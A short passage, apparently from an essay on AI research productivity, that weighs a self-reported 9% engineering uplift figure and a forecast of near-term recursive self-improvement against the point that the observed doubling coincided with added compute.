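The 9% is based on engineers' own reports of uplift, so it may be too high if they overestimate how much AI helps them. Cunningham and colleagues note that the figure has been rising. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself, possibly less than a year away. But the doubling METR found occurred while Anthropic was rapidly adding compute, so it doesn't show that progress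 would keep accelerating without more compute.
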